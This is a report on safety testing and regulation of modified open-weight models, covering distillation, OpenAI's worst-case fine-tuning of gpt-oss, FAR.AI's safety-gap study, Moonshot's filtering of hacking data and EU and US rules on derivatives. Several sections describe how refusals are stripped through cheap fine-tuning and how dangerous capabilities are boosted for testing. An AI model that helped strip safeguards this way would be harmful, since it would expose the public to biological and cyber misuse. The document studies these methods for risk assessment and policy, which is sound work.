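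A developer checking for subliminal learning may not know which trait to look for. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers had favorite colors, and a student sometimes developed a stronger preference for a related color than for its teacher's favorite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) proposes examining the student's parameter changes, which identifies the acquired trait without access to the training data. Such a method could eventually supplement behavioral tests, but it needs the original model for comparison.

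Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for the models distilled from R1, because they started from Llama and Qwen rather than R1's base model. It matters more when a company uses one version of a model to generate training data for the next, and both started from the same parameters. A fault that the company found and fixed in the newer version could then return through data that shows no sign of it.

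### Why a distilled model is more like a new drug

A metabolite consists largely of atoms from the parent drug, but a distilled model need not contain any of its teacher's parameters. R1's students are modified Llama and Qwen models, and only their training data comes from R1. Chae and colleagues note that the students carry both DeepSeek's MIT license and the license terms of the models they started from.

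A distilled model resembles a new drug designed to reproduce the effect of an existing one. Chemists can use the existing drug's record to decide which dangers to look for, but the new compound still needs its own safety tests. Testers can use a teacher model's results in the same way. If the teacher scores high on a test of pathogen knowledge, for example, they should check whether the student does too. They should not treat the teacher's score as an upper limit, because students sometimes outperform their teachers.

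A drug's developer can find out which metabolites the drug produces, but a teacher model's developer may not know that a student exists. Even if the developer suspects distillation, it may have no access to the student. Any duty to test the student would therefore have to fall mainly on whoever trained it.

This objection is weaker when one company makes both models. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from its own Qwen3-235B, so it knew about both and could test both. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that the student was trained without any of the reinforcement learning stages used for the teacher. The teacher's safety results still come from a model with different parameters and training.

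## OpenAI's test of the most dangerous derivative of gpt-oss

No developer can test every fine-tuned, merged or quantized version of a popular open-weight model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous versions they could and tested those. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests. An attacker who can download a model can also remove its refusals.

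### How OpenAI made the harmful versions

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could give gpt-oss a lot of further training but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers played the attacker themselves, training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

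OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none and did about as well as before on a test of advanced science questions. They also trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They published only an outline of the training and did not release the resulting models.

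OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a capability level called "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help making a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so the researchers used o3 as the main comparison. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

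### Biology results

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
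| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why unpublished laboratory procedures went wrong | Worse | Significantly better than the others |

Most of the improvement over the original gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. On the laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned version still fell short of human experts, although the researchers had trained it specifically to find errors in such procedures.

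SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The comparison with open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did no harmful fine-tuning on the other models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser.

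### Hacking results

The researchers trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a message. They held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Training raised its score on these slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and gpt-oss still scored below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, step by step. No model, including o3, completed any of these attacks without hints.

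Harmful training could add much less in hacking than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most 4 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably be noticed.

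### The release decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion, along with considerations such as the available safeguards, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The hacking results support that conclusion more strongly than the biology results do. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored close to o3 and slightly ahead of it on one test. Shortly before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the fine-tuned model's margin below High may have been small.

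### Reasoning from the worst case

The study's logic can be written as a short argument. Let C(d) be the capability of a derivative d in one field, such as biology, and let T be the highest acceptable level. Suppose the tester builds a derivative d* that is at least as capable as any that outsiders can make:

C(d) ≤ C(d*) for every feasible derivative d

If C(d*) ≤ T, then C(d) ≤ T for every milder derivative d, so one test for that risk covers thousands of derivatives. Toxicologists take a similar shortcut when they give animals much higher doses than patients will take.

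Nobody can prove that d* is the worst case, so the argument needs a margin for whatever the tester missed. Suppose the acceptable limit is 60 points on some test and the tester's most dangerous version scores 52. The conclusion still holds if outsiders can do 5 points better, since their version scores 57, but it fails if they can do 10 points better and reach 62.

OpenAI was in a good position to match outsiders, since few of them have comparable training methods, and anyone able to build an equally good model from scratch would have little need for gpt-oss. A small developer that ran the same test with less skill would have a weaker claim to match them. Even OpenAI's researchers say they may have fallen short, because they had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and used fairly simple tools around the model.

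The findings also hold only if later methods don't do much better. This is a particular concern for the hacking result, because better software around the model could correct some of the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor time management.

The argument also works only for risks that depend mainly on capability. For those risks, the tester can assume the model will comply with any request, because an attacker can remove the refusals, and then measure what the model can do. Accidents have no comparable worst case, so testing a version trained for hacking would not reveal that a hospital's 4-bit copy of gpt-oss gets drug doses wrong. The test also doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning will weaken refusals by accident, or how much harm would follow in fields that OpenAI did not test, such as fraud.

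### The safety gap in larger models

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, measured what happens to models of very different sizes when they lose their safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests answered

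and called the difference between the versions with and without safeguards the safety gap.

The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biology. Without safeguards, they answered up to 95 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion. At a 95 per cent compliance rate, the smallest Llama would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81.

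Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only the originals would not have shown that the danger without safeguards grew with model size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any of them is. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that answered every question at random would still score about 0.25. Most of the questions are also harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them well may be worse at giving usable instructions for an attack. In some cases, removing safeguards also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

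### Who runs worst-case tests

Few developers have published a study like OpenAI's. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) later checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025 by different organizations. Only gpt-oss came with a report on tests of this kind. The other nine were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5. Some of their developers may have run such tests without mentioning them, and the survey does not cover anything after October 2025.

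Support for these tests has grown faster than the number of published results. Casper and colleagues consider them necessary to assess the real risks of open-weight models. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, building on an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, listed pre-release testing for deliberate retraining among their research priorities. In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step for an open-weight release. Z.AI made GLM-4.5, one of the nine models without a published test, so its future releases will show whether it follows this advice.

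### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous before anyone could modify it. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. The company said it aimed not to release weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). It planned to publish the weights by November 4.

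Moonshot noticed that the model became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to attack systems. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without it. In the test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open-weight models.

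| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. It also kept K3.1 Pro below V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But the released model is still very good at hacking, and a derivative that regained half of the lost 9.5 points would overtake V4.1-Flash.

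Whether the protection lasts probably depends on how someone modifies the model. Judging by the experiments on forgetting, it should mostly survive quantization. Fine-tuning is a greater threat because an attacker could supply the missing kind of material, and even a company that fine-tuned the model to find bugs in its own software might unintentionally restore some of the skill.

Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning after developers had filtered dangerous material out of the initial training data. Protections added to a finished model have generally lasted no more than several hundred steps. However, the filtering results mainly concern biology, and the developers had excluded whole areas of knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, which overlaps heavily with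 defending computer systems.

Moonshot also did the removal late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro may retain security knowledge from K3's initial training. A model can also look up knowledge it lacks. In one experiment cited by Casper and colleagues, a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

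OpenAI's own filtering had little visible effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's initial training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that was trained without that reduction.

Moonshot's comparison measures what the removal achieved in the released model, but not how easily someone could reverse it. Maier mentions no attempt to train the skill back in. A worst-case test would retrain the skill and then repeat the same hacking tasks. The unfiltered version's 90.5 per cent is a rough guide to the likely result, though an attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking might do better.

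### Cost, rising baselines and aging tests

Worst-case tests can require a lot of computing power. Casper and colleagues say that trying every possible attack would take a prohibitive amount, since attacks can vary in data, training method and length, and a safeguard that withstands one may fail against another. Large models are even harder to test. FAR.AI's software can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about ten times that size.

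Some of this cost is hard to avoid, particularly for expert data and specialized tests. But Casper and colleagues note that an attack on a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, developers can afford at least a basic version of the test, which would show how a model behaves without refusals. They could reserve the full attempt to increase capabilities for their strongest models.

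A more serious objection is that comparing each new model with the best existing open-weight model can let small increases in danger add up to a large one. Ten successive releases that each add 3 points would add 30 in total, though each developer could truthfully report that its own model added little.

The baseline has risen quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 had overtaken it by late July, scoring 32 per cent to GLM-5.2's 24 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks, so an attacker might not have needed to remove them first.

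Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level does not rise with each release, so it may eventually rule out models that developers want to release. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Moonshot's standard is less strict because it compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that have been public for at least three months, and those models keep improving too.

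The test results also become outdated. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its results were already missing two important competitors when OpenAI published them. Someone who modifies gpt-oss today can use training methods, tools and data from stronger models that did not exist in August 2025. OpenAI could repeat the test, but it could not withdraw the model after a bad result, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses the checks before release.

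An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to improve gpt-oss when much stronger open-weight models are available, so the old test may matter less as it becomes less accurate. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but not about open-weight models in general, because the attacker can start from a newer model that may never have had a worst-case test.

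## Rules and proposals on who must assess a modified model

OpenAI tested the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make, but other people make most of the versions in use. A law could require either the original developer or the makers of those versions to assess them. The original developer usually has more money and knows more about the model, but cannot foresee every change. The maker of a derivative knows what changed, but may be a student with little computing power. So far, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly regulated the original developer, not small modifiers.

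### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the people or companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and put it on the European market. Providers generally must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

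The Act mentions that people can fine-tune one model into another, but it doesn't specify when they become providers themselves. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) took the view that they do so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate that figure use a fixed threshold instead:

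| What the modifier knows | Threshold (operations) |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute, C | C / 3 |
| Only that the original is a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fixed thresholds are a third of the amounts at which the Commission presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities (10^25) or is general-purpose (10^23).

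Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near them. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. The threshold for a systemic-risk model is about 800,000 times as high, and the lower fixed threshold is about 8,000 times as high. If the modifier knows the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of that compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so this means roughly a third of the original's training tokens, or 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion.

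The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. Such a modification probably also uses a lot of new data, which in the Commission's view justifies the duties on copyright and training data.

The European Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. An earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Someone modifying a 70-billion-parameter model would have reached it with about 7 billion tokens of training data, but would have needed about 70 billion tokens for a model a tenth the size.

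The European Commission also wanted to protect people who build on existing models. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning will not bring provider duties. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describe it as primarily forward-looking.

### What the threshold misses

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification weakened its safeguards. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the training used 50,000 tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the experiment used about a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Merging and ordinary quantization involve little or no training, so they would almost never reach it.

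The threshold also doesn't track capability well. Many of the cheap improvement techniques in the survey Williams and colleagues cite raised test scores more than training with twenty times the compute would have.

A lawyer could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing power it took. The guidelines allow this argument because they call the one-third criterion indicative. The FAQ makes the argument harder, since it says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

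Responsibility for smaller modifications stays with the original provider, if anyone has it. The Commission's reasoning implies that the provider can roughly foresee their effects. That assumption is fair for dangerous capabilities if the provider has run a good worst-case test, but much less fair for accidental damage, because researchers still can't predict how a given fine-tuning run will affect refusals.

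A provider's own derivatives fall under a stricter rule. The European Commission treats everything the provider develops after the main training run as the same model, giving distillation, quantization and merging as examples. For a systemic-risk model, the duty to assess risks covers all of that later work. If the provider releases a 4-bit copy, it must keep assessing that copy as part of the model. A volunteer who makes an identical copy from the published weights is not a provider, and nobody has a clear duty to test that copy.

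Fine-tuning through a company's own service is a borderline case because the customer chooses the data but the company keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor.

A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. Someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the change and the new data, while someone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties, including evaluating the model and notifying the Commission within two weeks. By training slightly longer, a company could go from having no duties as a provider to having nearly all of them.

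The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, someone who modifies a system may become its new provider if the result is high-risk. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for a high-risk medical use could have to assess it under these rules, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon. The rules depend on the product's use, which in this respect is a better guide to possible harm than the amount of training. But CERRE notes that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to pin down, and a person who uploads a fine-tuned model for anyone to use may not have one in mind.

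### Enforcement and possible changes

The one-third criterion seems unchanged in 2026, although much around it has changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law meant to simplify the AI Act, became applicable on July 27. On August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

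The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It had previously relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects these discussions to intensify. CADE also describes newer answers from the Commission, in which a modifier's duties may depend on control over the resulting system as well as on how much the model was modified.

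The Commission could still change these compute thresholds. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the AI Act's compute thresholds, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). One of the fixed thresholds for modifiers is a third of the threshold for the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the threshold for the most advanced models from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the one for modifiers would rise to 3.3 × 10^25, and even fewer modifiers would meet it.

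### Versions in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but gives little detail on which versions to evaluate. A voluntary code provides that detail. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explains that companies can sign the code to show they comply with the Act, and that its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models people often modify, are not listed as signatories. If their models are covered, they would have to show compliance in another way.

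Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define "model" to include many versions, such as copies fine-tuned for different purposes. When a company assesses systemic risk, it has to consider all the versions that together create the risk. These include at least

- the most advanced versions;
- the same versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations";
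- versions that are in wide use.

To satisfy this definition, a company has to test both the chatbot that customers see and a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The definition also includes widely used versions, so an older or weaker version can matter because of how many people use it.

The definition doesn't require a company to find and test every copy that outsiders modify, but those modifications still affect the assessment indirectly. Samwald and colleagues ask for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the company distributes the model, and they list the ease of removing safeguards as a source of risk. After release, a company might monitor software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the model. It must also give modifiers an easy way to report serious incidents.

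A company can skip some of the work for what the Code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". It first needs a reference model that it knows well, normally one that has already been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. (Models released before the Code also qualify if there is no reason to think their risks unacceptable.) It then compares the other model with the reference, one kind of risk at a time. Three conditions have to hold:

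1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. Small gains in capability are acceptable if they don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

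If all three conditions hold, the company need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report if the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, and it need not publish a summary of that report. It must still explain to the AI Office why the conditions are met.

Suppose a company has assessed a large model and then releases a smaller one distilled from it. The smaller model will probably pass the benchmark condition because it is less capable. But its refusals may be much weaker, as experiments on distillation have found. The third condition should catch this, but it depends partly on what the company knows, and a company that never tests the smaller model's refusals won't know of any difference. The AI Office could reply that the published experiments are reasonable grounds for concern. The condition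 would be harder to evade if it required the company to compare the two models' refusals directly, which takes little work.

A student model's weaker refusals matter less if the company judged the large model acceptable even without its safeguards. A less capable student should then be acceptable too, at least for risks that depend mainly on capability. The company can't assume this if it approved the large model only because its safeguards worked.

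### American laws

California's legislature came closest to making original developers responsible for derivatives made by others. Its bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

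This definition would probably have covered quantized and merged copies, but probably not distilled models, because a student model is not a copy of its teacher.

Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result as a new model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this compute threshold was 30 per cent of the training compute, close to the figure the EU later chose. But the threshold was a fixed number of operations, so for an original trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under the EU's rule.

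Critics of SB 1047 objected that a company could hardly publish a model's weights if it were held responsible for what others did to them. Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing the bill, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the EU's thresholds.

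A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which drops the concept of covered derivatives. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Chae and colleagues cite this as a reason it does little for most open-weight models. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, but people who modify someone else's model apparently become frontier developers only if they use that much computing power themselves. A developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of its own frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, and their published safety frameworks must explain how they decide.

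The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million. It applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training such models, so a start-up that distilled one would usually have been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

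New York's distillation clause would not have covered the best-known distilled models, whose teacher was DeepSeek-R1. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the minimum the clause set for a teacher model.

| Text | When a modifier becomes responsible | What the original developer must do about other people's derivatives |
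|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and Code | The change uses more than a third of the original training compute | For systemic-risk models, take foreseeable modifications into account |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Take reasonable care that they do not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | Apparently only if the modifier uses more than 10^26 operations | Nothing specific |
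| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | A large developer distills a covered model for over $5 million | Test whether modification could increase the risk of critical harm |

All four texts use computing power or its cost to decide which modifiers to regulate, mainly because a company can measure both before testing anything. None of them bases the decision on whether the modified model still refuses harmful requests or on how many people use it.

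### Duties on the original developer

Williams and colleagues set out three options for policymakers: regulate the original developers, regulate the modifiers, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. They expect that duties on original developers will be necessary. There are few such companies, they usually have the staff and money to test properly, and a safeguard built into the original can protect many derivatives. A regulator could require them to add particular safeguards or to limit what customers may do through a fine-tuning service.

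The Code of Practice largely follows this approach, which is unsurprising because Anderljung, one of the three authors, was also a vice-chair of a working group that drafted it.

Williams and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of the approach. An original developer can't predict or prevent every harmful modification. If its safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the person who removed them. Developers who fear penalties may also forbid useful modifications or stop publishing weights.

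Tse and colleagues would have developers of the most capable open-weight models consider a whole range of likely variants before release. They list many ways to alter a model, among them fine-tuning, quantization, merging, distillation and direct editing of the weights, and they distinguish four kinds of people who might do so:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools;
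- skilled developers with a single powerful computer;
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model;
- actors with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

These groups can't be assessed in isolation, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a lower level of capability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. In their scheme, a developer should release weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its possible modifications, including maliciously fine-tuned versions.

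The amount of testing would depend on how capable the model is. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Developers would also re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or release method.

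Tse and colleagues don't say how many variants a developer should test, and nobody knows how common each kind will be. The pre-release methods they recommend are mostly worst-case tests and comparisons with existing models, which reveal little about accidental loss of safeguards. Their framework is also voluntary, and Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind it, would be judging its own releases. It may still influence practice, because Z.AI has publicly accepted that its responsibility as a developer extends beyond the version it uploads.

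Toh and Jain would instead limit who can obtain the weights. Small models for education would stay open to everyone. More capable models for research would require registration and controls that increase with capability. The most capable models could not be downloaded, and only vetted organizations could use them, under agreements that let the operator record and revoke access. Public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would assign models to these tiers, based partly on evidence of whether the models' safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning.

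This would largely solve the problem of unknown derivatives for the most capable models, but it would give up most of what makes open weights useful. It also does nothing about models that are already public. Toh and Jain accept that open release is worth the risk for less capable models, and most of the derivatives discussed here come from such models.

### Modifiers as makers of generic drugs

The maker of a generic drug does not repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. It normally gives both products to a small group of volunteers and measures the drug levels in their blood. US regulators generally accept the generic if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two products lies between 80 and 125 per cent, for both total exposure and peak concentration. The generic's maker pays for this study, which costs far less than the original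 trials.

Williams and colleagues use generic drugs, modified aircraft, and upstream controls on chemicals and food as case studies for regulating modified models. The comparison with generic drugs offers a sensible way to divide the costs, in which the original developer pays for the full evaluation once and each modifier pays only for a smaller test to show that the earlier results still apply.

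It suits quantized models best, because their makers want the behavior to stay the same. By Singh's formula, a few hundred prompts can be enough to re-test a small model's refusals, so a volunteer group could run the test.

The comparison is weaker for other derivatives. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so similar levels in the blood are good evidence that it will act in the same way. No single measurement provides such evidence for a model, because its knowledge and its refusals can change separately. A fine-tuned model is also supposed to differ from the original, so its maker would have to show that only the intended behavior had changed.

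A more basic difference is that a regulator has already approved the brand-name drug. Showing that a derivative is equivalent to its original proves little about safety if nobody has shown that the original is safe. To show equivalence, the modifier also needs the original's test results, preferably answer by answer, and developers rarely publish those.

### Better information and legal liability

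Modifiers often lack the information they need to assess their own work. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier may not know how the original developer trained the model, and that someone who fine-tunes through a company's service can't inspect or repair the weights. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model may be better placed to find and fix a problem than a customer of a closed one.

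Chae and colleagues want to improve the documentation that accompanies models. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a model card and 75.2 per cent had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2 per cent mentioned an acceptable-use policy. More popular models were not better documented. Much of the safety content consisted of general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful text, without supporting tests. The survey counted safety-related keywords, so it probably overstates how many cards contain useful safety information.

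One proposal is a standard safety card that records which models and synthetic data a model comes from, how its makers trained it to be safe, and how it behaved in safety tests. Test results copied from the original would describe a different model, so an accurate card would require new tests after each significant modification. The card would also help the next person in the chain, who may not know now which earlier results to look up.

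Original developers could require such tests in their licenses, but the licenses they now use would make this difficult. Of the 500 models, 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which give everyone broad rights to modify and redistribute the model and leave little legal room for further conditions. These licenses also rely on copyright, which may not protect a model's weights at all. Even a well-drafted condition would be hard to enforce, because the developer usually doesn't know who has modified the model.

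Under Williams and colleagues' third option, governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify when a modifier is liable for harm under existing law, without creating new duties. This keeps regulation narrow and adds no burden for careful hobbyists. It also gives a company some reason to test its model, since a court might consider failure to test negligent.

Liability works only if victims can show what caused the harm, which is difficult with modified models. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing harm, and suggest that this may be partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. A person defrauded with the help of a chatbot will rarely learn which model it used, let alone whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. The small number of verified cases could also mean that such harm is still uncommon, which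 would weaken the argument for any new duties.

### The burden on small developers and open research

The best argument against a general duty on modifiers is that there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face in early 2025, many of them modified versions of others. If each took an hour to check, checking them all would take about 450 working years, and most of that time would go to models that almost nobody uses. Regulation also tends to cost small organizations more in proportion to their size, since a graduate student doesn't have a multinational's lawyers to work out whether a rule applies.

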